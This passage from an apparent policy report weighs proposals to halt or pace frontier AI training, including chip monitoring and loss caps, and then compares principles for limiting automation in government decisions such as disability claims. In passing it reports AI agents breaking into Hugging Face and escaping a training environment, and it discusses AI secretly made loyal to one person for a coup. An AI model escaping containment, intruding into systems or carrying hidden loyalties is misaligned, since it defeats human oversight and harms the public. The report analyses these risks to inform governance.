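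Loss has also been falling much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed figures from OpenAI, which had tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. At the earlier rate, loss would have taken eleven months to fall by 0.02, the width of Pachocki's window. At the later rate it takes about seven weeks, which leaves little time to negotiate the next limit.

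Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but pointed out that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. For example, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. A cap on pretraining would encourage laboratories to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. The MIRI draft avoids this gap by counting reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as training.

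Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so its models get a lower perplexity per token and would look closer to any limit. OpenAI staff answered that this is easy to correct. Under the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman raised a more serious worry, that a developer could make a model slightly worse at predicting text while hardly reducing the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim thought most other measures were even easier to game.

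For a treaty between states that distrust each other, compute is easier to verify than perplexity because inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips used and how long they ran, without seeing the model. To measure perplexity, they would have to run the model on text it had never been trained on. The parties could set the legal limit in compute and use perplexity to decide how fast to lower it.

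### Checks: counting chips and auditing companies

Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a few manufacturers. Under the MIRI draft, governments would first look for the chips already in use, through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity consumption, inspections, whistleblowers and their intelligence agencies. They would then track every new chip from the factory. Scher and colleagues argue for including the old chips, although tracking only new ones would be easier and these will soon outnumber the old. They say the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small a share of the total they are.

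Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access, and would first establish whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later take over part of this work.

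The draft sets the line at 16 because sixteen H100s, even at full speed, would take two years to finish a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP. Each H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations per second, so sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10^16 and could finish a run of 10^22 FLOP in a week. To prevent people from getting round the limit by linking several small clusters, the draft also counts chips as one cluster if they share a site, have a fast connection or work on the same task. The margin depends on the research ban, because after three more years of progress at the past rate, the same sixteen chips could match today's two-year run in less than a month.

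Research is harder to inspect than hardware. The draft relies on the small number of people with the right skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview them, and they could report violations. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar techniques in the medium-sized runs that the agreement allows, as a sign of forbidden research.

A slowdown among companies could start with much simpler checks. Larsen and Dean, whose plan moves computing power from research to serving customers, want each company to log every workload with its chip-hours, user and data. The company would sort the workloads into research that makes models more capable and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about thirty randomly chosen projects from the second group, and an outside auditor would check the result. They admit that this basic version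 is not robust enough, because a company could do the research on computers outside the audit or label it as something harmless. They estimate that further measures could keep the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. Altman and Brockman, by comparison, did not say who would check compliance with their limits or what would happen to a company that broke them.

### Whether rivals would cheat or race ahead

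The most common objection to a halt is that rivals would ignore it, and Amodei made a version of this objection when he rejected a pause in November. Scher and colleagues accept the premise and estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries stopped together but did not make others comply, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

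They therefore want the coalition to deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out, to impose sanctions, and, as a last resort, to disrupt dangerous projects. They acknowledge that these measures may fail, and that leaders may one day have to choose between the risk that a covert project succeeds and the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The draft leaves existing chips intact, so a country that openly left the agreement could start training quickly. If the parties destroyed the chips and the chip factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, but everyone would lose the use of present AI.

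The agreement's governing council is another weak point. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would approve inspections at short notice by consensus. This seems to let either country block an inspection of its own sites. Each would then have to rely on its own satellites and spies, and the draft explicitly supports their use.

The institute also replies that the alternatives are worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a coordinated halt with three other futures. In the first, the US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide, and the paper rates the risks of losing control of AI, war and permanent bad government as high. In the second, governments leave companies largely alone, and the risks of misuse and loss of control are high. In the third, countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage, which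 makes war the main danger. The paper rates all these risks as low under a halt, except bad government, which it rates as medium. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers who already favoured a halt and who assumed that it would work, which is the point in dispute.

Someone could be convinced of the danger and still doubt that a treaty is the right remedy. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues at length that superintelligence would kill everyone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book makes a much thinner case that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must enact it now. On timing, Scher and colleagues argue that each year of delay puts more chips in more places, gives states time to build secret facilities, and brings the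 world closer to a model that is dangerous merely to run.

As an intermediate step, Barnett and Scher suggest building an "Off Switch", their term for the laws, institutions and technical means for halting on demand. They argue that governments should build it even if they doubt they will ever need a halt, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and other threats. The proposal is close to what the laboratory employees asked for in July 2026. Building the Off Switch would also test whether inspections work before anyone's security depended on them.

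### Exemptions: which AI could still run

The MIRI draft would let most present uses of AI continue. Existing models could keep running, and developers could still build systems for particular tasks, such as driving cars. The benefits office from the previous section would keep its model, which it would lose under the civil-society statement of September 2026, because that statement asks companies to withdraw frontier models. The office could also fine-tune its model. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 100 million tokens from the office's own files, this would take about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 0.5% of the level at which monitoring starts. But if the office ran the model on a large cluster of its own, it would have to move the chips to a monitored facility.

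This leniency depends on stopping early. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or that could do much of AI research, governments will have to control use as well as training. OpenAI's models have since broken into Hugging Face, so parties negotiating now would have to decide whether any existing models are already too dangerous to exempt.

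A company slowdown needs finer distinctions, because the same laboratory does safety work, builds products and improves its models. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They would exempt narrow safety research and narrow product development, so that companies can spend spare computing power on safety and outsiders keep access to the models. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because taking computing power from a harmless project does less damage than leaving it with a dangerous one. Westover and Sheffield would drop some of the exemptions if experts could not agree on how to apply them.

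The MIRI draft does not exempt military and intelligence projects from the ban. Each state promises not to develop superintelligence "by any means" and to prevent anyone else within its jurisdiction from doing so. Scher and colleagues count secret state projects among the main threats to the agreement, so an exemption for armed forces would defeat its purpose. A defence ministry could still use existing models to summarise intelligence. However, its large clusters would have to be in monitored facilities, and they concede that verification could leak sensitive information, which few armed forces would welcome. OpenAI's proposal applies to laboratories, so it would not cover a state's own project unless the government accepted the same limits.

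### Whether a halt gives governments too much power

To enforce the halt, governments would track chips, watch training runs and keep records of researchers. They could use the same powers against political opponents or to favour particular companies. SiliconANGLE quotes Altman expressing a related fear about people so alarmed by AI that they say "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety."

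Scher and colleagues admit that parts of their plan are open to authoritarian abuse, but think the current course is more dangerous. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that the US government already conducts surveillance, controls exports, inspects nuclear plants and restricts some nuclear research. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries as safeguards.

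This reply is more convincing the nearer superintelligence is. If it is a few years away, a register of chips looks like a small intrusion. If it is decades away or impossible, governments would gain new powers and citizens would get nothing in return. The reply also barely covers power between countries. Only members could own chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Small states would have to accept limits set by the United States and China, which could veto any decision by the body that applies the rules.

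### End: what would lift the halt

A fixed term is the easiest exit condition to apply. Companies can plan for it, and a government cannot prolong the halt by inventing new requirements. But the end date is set without knowing what researchers will have learned by then. Scher and colleagues think that five years might greatly reduce the risk but still not be enough.

The Statement on Superintelligence asks instead for scientific consensus and public support. A consensus test can respond to new evidence, but someone has to decide which scientists count and how many may dissent. Scientists are still some way from agreeing. In a 2023 survey cited in the MIRI draft, 38 percent of respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Stein-Perlman doubts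 that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is.

The MIRI draft makes the test somewhat more concrete. Its suggested conditions include an alignment field with a record of solving relevant problems for years, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, controls on misuse, and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. Leaders could add unemployment or the concentration of power to the list, but each addition would make the halt harder to end. Pachocki's milestone, a new way of monitoring models, is narrower and easier to verify, but meeting it would only permit the next step.

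Pollsters can measure public support, but they have mostly asked whether people want a halt, not what would persuade them to end one. In April 2023, 69 percent of the more than 20,000 US adults YouGov surveyed said they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In a poll of 2,000 US adults published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That figure combines people who would accept development after such proof with people who would never accept it. Whether a halt could meet an exit condition that requires public support depends on the size of each group. Both polls covered only Americans, while the halt would be global.

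### Lost benefits and a sudden jump

A halt would also delay the benefits of more capable models. Altman and Brockman point to scientific discovery, treatments for disease and defence against cyberattacks, and consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful capabilities and hurt industry and financial markets. Existing models would keep running, so the lost benefits would be limited to what better models would add, but they would grow with every year of the halt.

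Whether the delay is worth it depends heavily on the odds of disaster. Suppose, as an extreme case, that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it was finished. About 60 million people die each year, so 600 million would die during a ten-year delay. A 10 percent chance that superintelligence would instead kill all 8 billion people means 800 million deaths on average. If waiting removed that risk completely, it would be worth waiting up to about thirteen years, or about sixteen months if the risk were 1 percent.

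Scher and colleagues base their case on a 10 percent risk and want a halt that could last decades, which is too long under these assumptions. They could answer that no technology will end all death and that extinction would also deprive future generations of their lives, both of which favour a longer halt. Still, the calculation explains why people who expect large benefits and small risks want a short halt or none.

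Another objection is that progress would accumulate during the halt and arrive all at once when it ended. If developers could not train larger models for three years but kept improving their methods at the past rate, the first training run after the halt would achieve as much as a run 27 times larger would have before it. More and better chips would add to the jump. Stein-Perlman makes this criticism of the perplexity proposal, arguing that a cap on models leaves companies free to accumulate better algorithms, and that if China stole them, the slowdown would probably end immediately.

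The MIRI draft's ban on research would prevent most of this build-up, but it is also the most intrusive part of the agreement. Larsen and Dean would instead limit the computing power available for such research. The parties could also raise the threshold in steps when the halt ended and examine each new generation of models before allowing the next. OpenAI's successive limits would work similarly, but they would not restrict research between one limit and the next.

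### How two halts in biology ended

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. The following February the Asilomar conference replaced the halt with precautions graded by risk, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms failed to appear.

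The second halt began in October 2014, when the United States government, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread. It allowed some of the affected projects to resume early. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a procedure for reviewing proposals for such experiments one by one. In May 2025 the White House again ordered a stop to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

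Both halts ended when the people in charge had a procedure for letting the work continue under control, rather than on a fixed date or after the work was proven safe. Biologists in 1975 could describe that procedure within months because they knew how to contain bacteria. Reviewers of gain-of-function research needed three years, even though they only had to decide what one government would fund. An AI halt could end the same way if developers had containment that worked, but OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that they did not yet have it.

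### OpenAI's pauses and the politics of late 2026

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A later pause, from 20 September to 1 October, followed an agent's escape from a training environment and covered testing as well as training. OpenAI says this pause came "at a real competitive cost", and Altman and Brockman use it to argue for shared rules. The pauses show that a company can stop at short notice, but they were too brief, and too much under OpenAI's own control, to show whether rivals would respect a common limit.

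Constantin reports that Altman also told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Amodei and the leaders of 22 countries and institutions made appeals that month too, but none of these appeals committed any state to a limit on training.

*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles for legislation in Amodei's second essay: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. Amodei rejects a halt, but his speed limit would face some of the same problems, because someone would have to choose what to measure and check that companies complied. The evaluators could do part of that checking without a worldwide search for chips. However, they could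 not tell whether laboratories in other countries were complying, and MIRI's chip inspections are meant to check that.

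## Choosing a principle for where government automation should end

Even under the strict treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted, a ministry could keep running existing models, so it needs its own reasons for leaving a task to people. Scholars have offered at least seven such reasons since the 1970s. The scholars disagree mainly about whether some work should stay with people however well a machine does it.

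### Tasks that demand wisdom

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought some work should always be left to people. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by searching each sentence for keywords and turning the user's own words back into a question. ELIZA understood nothing, but people confided in it, and Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly they became attached, according to *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023).

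In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum conceded that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might sometimes get them right, but argued that they would do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concluded, in a passage Berry reprints in *Judging Computation* (2024), that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

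The argument depends on a distinction between judgement and calculation. A computer applies rules to its inputs and reaches a single result. A person judging someone else also draws on the experience of living among other people. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that he saw no limit to how intelligent a computer could become, but that its intelligence would remain alien in some human affairs because it would learn about the world so differently from a human being. He had also warned in 1972 that no human is responsible any longer for "what the machine says", which leaves people no basis for challenging it.

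McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, asked what could be wrong with a machine psychotherapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that the harm a cure does also matters. He feared that patients of a machine would come to see themselves as objects. Researchers could in principle test this claim, but Weizenbaum offered only his belief. A claimant who has waited eight months for an official's decision might feel more like an object than one who got a correct answer from software the same day.

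A government that followed Weizenbaum would let computers calculate a pension but not sentence an offender or commit a patient to hospital. He gave no full list of tasks that demand wisdom, so officials would have to decide whether asylum, child custody or disability decisions demand it.

### Whether the machine does better than the officials

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, starts from the faults of human officials, who get tired, forget things, hold prejudices and disagree with one another. The outcome of a claim can therefore depend on which official handles it. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Alicia Lai describe a human bureaucracy as a kind of algorithm too, made up of brains and office procedures. On this view, a critic of automation has to show that a machine does worse than the people it would replace, not just that it makes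 mistakes.

An agency would compare officials and software on accuracy, speed, cost and fairness, and automate the tasks that software did better overall. No task would be off limits in advance, and the boundary would move as the software improved. An agency that kept people on a job they did worse would have to explain why. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, argues that responsible automation would serve the democratic principles behind administrative law, so the law would not need a complete overhaul.

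Solove and Matsumi (2024) doubt that human and algorithmic decisions can be compared so directly. They argue that algorithms often rely too heavily on quantifiable data, which changes the nature of the decision. For example, an official may ask whether a claimant is in too much pain to work, while the software measures how closely her records resemble those of past claimants who succeeded. Even a nearly perfect measure of that resemblance could fail to show whether she is in too much pain to work. They add that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be.

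Coglianese accepts part of this. He writes that human offices can be "cold and sterile", but that extreme automation could cause a crisis in human care. An agency could include kindness and a chance to be heard among the things it compares. It would then have to decide how many extra errors to accept in exchange for a sympathetic official, and more testing cannot settle that question.

The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. Different officials make different mistakes, so a claimant refused by one may succeed with another on appeal. A single system used nationwide is likely to repeat its mistake for every claimant with the same unusual condition.

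### A right to a person, or to a machine that works

European data-protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that seriously affect them. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq considered four justifications for such a right and rejected all of them.

The first candidate principle was accuracy. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq argues that reviewing a machine's decisions one at a time could make results worse, because the people who appeal do not always have a good case. He imagines wealthy parents contesting low grades that their children deserved. If the human reviewers give in, the total number of errors rises.

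Another possible justification is that people should be able to take part in the decision and give their side. Huq replies that many benefit rules turn on a fixed list of facts, so anything else a claimant says cannot change the result. If the list leaves out something relevant, the agency should add it for everyone rather than rely on each person to raise it.

Some people object that automated decisions come without reasons and treat individuals as members of a group. But officials often give no reasons either, as when an appeal court declines to hear a case. Huq argues that designers build their reasons into a system when they choose its data and its goal. He also sees nothing wrong in general with basing decisions on group data, since governments already do this when they require seat belts and vaccines.

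The last candidate principle is automation's effect on society, including the power it gives the state. Huq shares this concern but doubts that individuals can correct the problem by each demanding a human decision. He allows that requiring a person could usefully slow some activities, such as killing by drone.

Huq would limit machines to the decisions they are suited to make, which are those an agency makes in large numbers and with enough past data to learn from. Huq would exclude decisions that involve a moral judgement or depend on a quality with no measurable equivalent, such as a teacher's contribution to a class. Within those limits, people would have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" from a system that has sound data and respects due process, privacy and equality.

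This right would protect people as a group better than it would protect any one of them. Huq says that a mistake in someone's case does not by itself wrong that person, and that what matters is whether the system was flawed. A claimant who loses her income through a rare error in an excellent system would therefore have no complaint. In Huq's own example, an automated background check denied housing assistance to Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and only "one conscientious human being" who looked into it found that the system had flagged her in error. Huq's answer is a better background check, which may help later applicants but would not have gotten Taylor the assistance she was denied.

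### Expertise as the source of an agency's power

In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) ask what entitles an agency to make decisions. The US Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress and does not provide for agencies that make and apply their own rules. Judges and scholars accept these agencies because a complex society needs officials who know a subject and can respond quickly when circumstances change. They argue that if officials buy software they do not understand and cannot adjust, they no longer offer that knowledge or flexibility, and the reason for giving them power disappears. Congress could hire the software company itself, without an agency in between.

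Their main example is from Arkansas, where in 2016 the human services department replaced the nurses who assessed how much home care disabled people needed with an algorithm built by a software company. The system cut care for an amputee because he had no "foot problems". It left severely disabled people alone for hours without food, medicine or access to a toilet. In court, officials admitted they did not know how it worked, and its designers could not or would not explain it.

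Calo and Citron distinguish automation from outsourcing to human contractors, who can still know the subject, give reasons and respond to a new situation. They acknowledge that court cases probably show automation at its worst, although many more failures may have gone unchallenged. Officials could learn to understand their systems and keep the power to change them, but after two decades of evidence Calo and Citron doubt that many will. They blame legislatures for much of this, because agencies mostly turn to automation when they lack money and staff.

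Calo and Citron argue that agencies should adopt automated tools that add to officials' expertise and reject those that replace it. For instance, police in Charlotte, North Carolina, used machine learning to identify officers at risk of misconduct so that supervisors could step in. Officials could also simulate a policy's effects before choosing one. This line excludes most systems that grant or deny benefits and rights automatically, though Calo and Citron admit it is hard to draw. An official who relies too much on a bad simulation could do as much damage as a bad benefits algorithm.

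In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), Jake Stone and Brent Mittelstadt argue that this approach misunderstands legitimacy, and that scholars too often equate the right to decide with expertise, accuracy, fairness or public acceptance. Political philosophers usually look to consent, to reasons that all citizens could accept, or to democratic authorisation. If a parliament openly debated and approved an automated benefits system, democratic authorisation might make the system legitimate even if no official could explain the code. An agency that automated without legal authority would be acting illegitimately, however expert it was.

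### Rules and discretion

Officials who deal with the public have some freedom in how they apply the rules. A housing officer, for example, may accept a late form from someone who has just left hospital. In *Artificial Intelligence, Discretion, and Bureaucracy* (2019), public administration scholar Justin Bullock sorts tasks by how much of this discretion they need. Checking whether a payment arrived by the due date needs little, because there are few exceptions and the method is known, while deciding whether a child is safe at home needs a lot, because there are many exceptions and no agreed method. AI fits the simple, predictable tasks best. In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (2019), Matthew Young, Bullock and Jesse Lecy recommend automating work that needs little discretion and using AI mainly to support people on work that needs more.

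This is the easiest of the seven principles for a ministry to apply, because managers can break a service into steps and check whether the rules already settle the answer at each one. It also explains why a service can be partly automated.

But rules usually leave more undecided than they seem to, so programmers have to make choices when they translate a law into code. Calo and Citron report that programmers put more than 900 rules into Colorado's benefits system without the public consultation that new rules require, and that some of the rules contradicted the law. The averaging rule in Australia's Robodebt scheme was simple, but it was also unlawful. A ministry that automates only rule-bound steps still needs a lawyer to check that the code contains the right rule.

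Huq points out that when officials apply a loose standard to thousands of cases, they may in effect create detailed rules of their own. An agency could also move the boundary by writing these rules down and automating them. Claimants would get more equal treatment, but officials could no longer make an exception for someone whose circumstances the rules didn't cover.

### Predicting what a person will do

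Many government systems forecast behaviour, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date or a parent will neglect a child. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan reject a particular use of such forecasts in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). Their target is software that uses machine learning to predict an individual's future and then bases a decision about that individual on the prediction. They examined eight prominent applications, in areas that included criminal justice, child welfare and hiring, and found the same seven flaws recurring. A tool that helps judges decide whom to jail before trial could have all of them:

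- An accurate prediction does not ensure a good decision. The tool may correctly predict that someone will miss court without showing that a text message reminder would have been enough.
- The data measure something other than what officials care about. Courts want to prevent crime, but police records show arrests.
- The people in the training data differ from those the tool later assesses, because they lived in another place or at another time.
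- Much of what happens to people is unpredictable by any method.
- The tool is less accurate for some groups than for others, and adjusting the software cannot fully correct this.
- Defendants have no good way to contest a forecast about themselves.
- Once people know what the tool measures, they change their behaviour to suit it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that these systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promise, and would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use one. A government that followed this principle would not decide a person's future on such a forecast unless the system's developers could answer all seven points. It could still use machine learning to read handwriting or predict demand for hospital beds.

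Good evidence supports the claim about unpredictability. In a contest that Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams used thousands of facts about each of about 4,000 families to predict outcomes such as a teenager's school grades or a family's eviction. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple formula that used four facts.

But a judge without software must still guess which defendants will return for trial, and most of the seven flaws also affect that guess. Huq sees no obvious objection to using group data for predictions in bail and parole decisions. Whether a government should drop a forecasting tool therefore depends partly on what it would do instead. It could avoid forecasting by sending every defendant a reminder, but if it let each judge rely on instinct, the judges would still be forecasting, only less visibly.

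Coston and Kawakami (2022) take a less absolute position in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. They allow that some predictive tools might be justified, and they offer questions an agency can ask before building one. The questions are based on the social science concept of validity, which concerns whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

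### A state that no longer needs its people

Two papers from 2025 address what happens when a government automates thousands of tasks, each of which may look harmless. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Rulers who mistreat citizens badly enough risk losing the taxes, office staff and soldiers they provide. If AI produced most of the wealth and did most of the state's work, governments would have less reason to listen. Institutions would gradually stop serving human interests, even if no AI system rebelled, and by then people would lack the power to correct them.

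Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and some may refuse. A leader with enough capable AI systems could manage without them. The danger is greatest if the systems are loyal to one person, if someone has secretly built such a loyalty into them, or if a small group has exclusive access to the strongest models. Davidson and his coauthors recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with a coup, and that several institutions share access and check each other.

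*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses countries that live on oil revenue, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, to illustrate how a state behaves when it does not depend on its citizens. It claims that most people in such countries live in abject poverty. This is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little political power. These two countries are therefore better evidence that citizens of such a state lose influence than that they lose income.

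*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment and argues that they all rest on the assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption. If progress stalled while governments still needed many workers, the danger would be much smaller. Officials and soldiers have also carried out terrible orders in the past, which is reason to doubt how much protection human staff provide. An AI system that reliably refused unlawful commands might be a stronger check than a frightened conscript, if citizens could verify that nobody had tampered with it.

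This principle limits the total amount of automation but gives little help in deciding whether to automate any single task. Replacing one benefits clerk has no noticeable effect on the balance of power, but if every ministry reasons that way, none of them will find a point to stop. A government that took the argument seriously might set a minimum number of human staff in the army, police, tax service and election offices, where a refusal to cooperate matters most. The United Arab Emirates' target for agentic AI instead requires a minimum level of automation.

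### One disability claim under all seven principles

Suppose a 52-year-old US warehouse worker with a damaged spine and depression applies for disability benefits. The Social Security Administration asks up to five questions in order. Is she earning more than a set amount? Is her condition severe, and will it last at least a year or end in death? Does it match or equal one on an official list? If not, can she still do her old job? If not, could she do any other work, given her age, education and experience?

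Software can answer the first question from payroll records. The last two are much harder, because someone has to work out from conflicting medical notes how long she can sit, lift or concentrate. Since 1978 the agency has settled part of the answer with tables that combine physical capacity, age, education and skills. If she can manage only seated work and has no skills that transfer to it, the tables may count her as disabled at 52 but not at 48. They do not cover her depression, so an official has to weigh that separately.

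| Principle | What software could do | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Moral fitness (Weizenbaum) | Check earnings and organise the file | Judge whether she can work |
| Comparison (Coglianese) | Decide the whole claim, if it does better than officials | Whatever they do better than the software |
| Well-calibrated machine (Huq) | Decide the parts for which good data exist | Settle moral questions and audit the system |
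| Expertise (Calo and Citron) | Help officials understand her condition | Decide the claim and explain the decision |
| Discretion (Bullock) | Check earnings and apply the tables | Weigh her pain and depression |
| Prediction (Wang and colleagues) | Assess her present condition | Decide anything that depends on her future |
| Dependence on citizens (Kulveit and colleagues) | Decide this claim, though not most of what the state does | Staff enough of the state to be able to refuse orders |

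All of these principles allow software to check her earnings. Most of them would rule out a system like the one in Arkansas, for different reasons. The Arkansas system did worse than the nurses it replaced, it was badly calibrated, and the officials responsible for it could not explain it.

The principles lead to different conclusions about a system that works. A future model might read her whole file, agree with panels of specialists more often than officials do, and send her written reasons the next day. Coglianese's test supports using it, and Huq would probably agree if the model met his standards and the remaining questions were factual. Calo and Citron would want officials who understood the reasons and could change the result. Weizenbaum would still reject it, because nobody who knows what it is to be in pain would have considered her case.

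Whether Wang and colleagues' objection applies depends on how the agency built the system. A model that measures how far a person can bend her back makes no forecast, but one that predicts whether she will return to work does. Judging whether her condition will last a year also requires a forecast, and a human doctor has to make it too.

The agency could also treat approvals and refusals differently. It already uses a computer model to pick out claims that are very likely to succeed, so that staff can handle them quickly. It could let software approve the clearest claims and have a person consider all the others. Most of the harm that critics describe comes from wrongly refusing or cutting support, so this would address many of their concerns. Huq would point out that wrong approvals use money that could have gone to someone in need. And if officials knew that the software had not approved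 the remaining claims, they might become too quick to refuse them.

### Which limits move as AI improves

Coglianese's boundary is meant to move, since every gain in accuracy, speed or fairness strengthens the case for automating the work. Bullock's boundary also moves as AI improves. In 2019 few programs could deal with an unexpected letter from a claimant, while today's language models can read one and suggest how it affects the case. If discretionary work should stay with people because machines cannot handle exceptions, the case for keeping it there is weakening. The principle still holds in a different form if discretion is a kind of authority that an official holds by law and must answer for, because a more capable model does not acquire that authority unless a legislature grants it.

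Huq's standard stays the same, but more systems can meet it. His exclusion of moral judgements is harder to defend. He wrote in 2020 that there was no reason to think machines could make such decisions effectively in the foreseeable future. Language models can now produce long arguments about moral questions, although a government should not necessarily enforce an answer just because it is well argued.

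Better methods and data could correct some of the flaws that Wang and colleagues found, including a mismatch between the training data and the people a tool assesses. They could do less about accidents that have not happened yet, or about people who change their behaviour to suit the tool. A judge with a better forecast of who will miss court would still have to decide whether to use jail or a reminder.

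Calo and Citron's argument could support either limiting automation or extending it. If officials understand each new generation of software less than the last, their claim to expertise weakens. But if the software itself had the knowledge and flexibility that once justified agencies, a legislature would have the same reason to delegate power to software as it once had to delegate it to officials. Anyone who wanted to keep human decisions would then need a different argument, such as one based on democratic consent.

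Weizenbaum's objection would still apply after almost any improvement in AI, because he never based it on computers' lack of intelligence. He did say that people should not "now" give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody knew how to make them wise, so that part of his objection could change if someone learns how. His fear of what machine judgement does to people's view of themselves does not depend on whether computers can be made wise.

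The argument about dependence gets stronger as AI improves, because better systems make the state less reliant on its staff and excellent ones make staff unnecessary. The evidence that would persuade Coglianese to automate a task would therefore also worry Kulveit and colleagues, at least once it covered most of a government's work.

### What the public accepts

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 US adults on what role AI should have in various activities. About 70 percent wanted it to play at least a small part in searching for fraud in government benefit claims, and about 60 percent thought it should help identify criminal suspects. But about 60 percent said AI should have no role in decisions on how to govern the country.

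Respondents apparently accept the use of AI to investigate people more readily than its use to govern them. This roughly matches Weizenbaum's distinction, but it fits the record of harm less well, because governments have done some of the worst damage with automated welfare fraud detection. The wording may explain part of the result, since "at least a small role" could mean listing files for an official to read or cutting off payments automatically, and respondents may have imagined only the listing of files. Most respondents also do not live on the benefits in question.

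A British survey of about 3,500 people, which the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in 2025, suggests that safeguards affect people's attitudes to AI. Seventy-two percent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent about two years earlier. Eighty-eight percent thought it was important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm.

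Such views may change as people get used to the technology. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public, which now prefers human decisions, may eventually call for AI to decide instead. Stone and Mittelstadt's warning also applies here, since a majority can accept a system that treats a minority unlawfully.

Following public opinion can also do harm. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at predicting which homes had dangerous water pipes. Huq recounts that in 2018 the city gave in to pressure from residents and let people choose where to dig instead of the tool. Crews then found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

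## Testing a government system for errors before it is used

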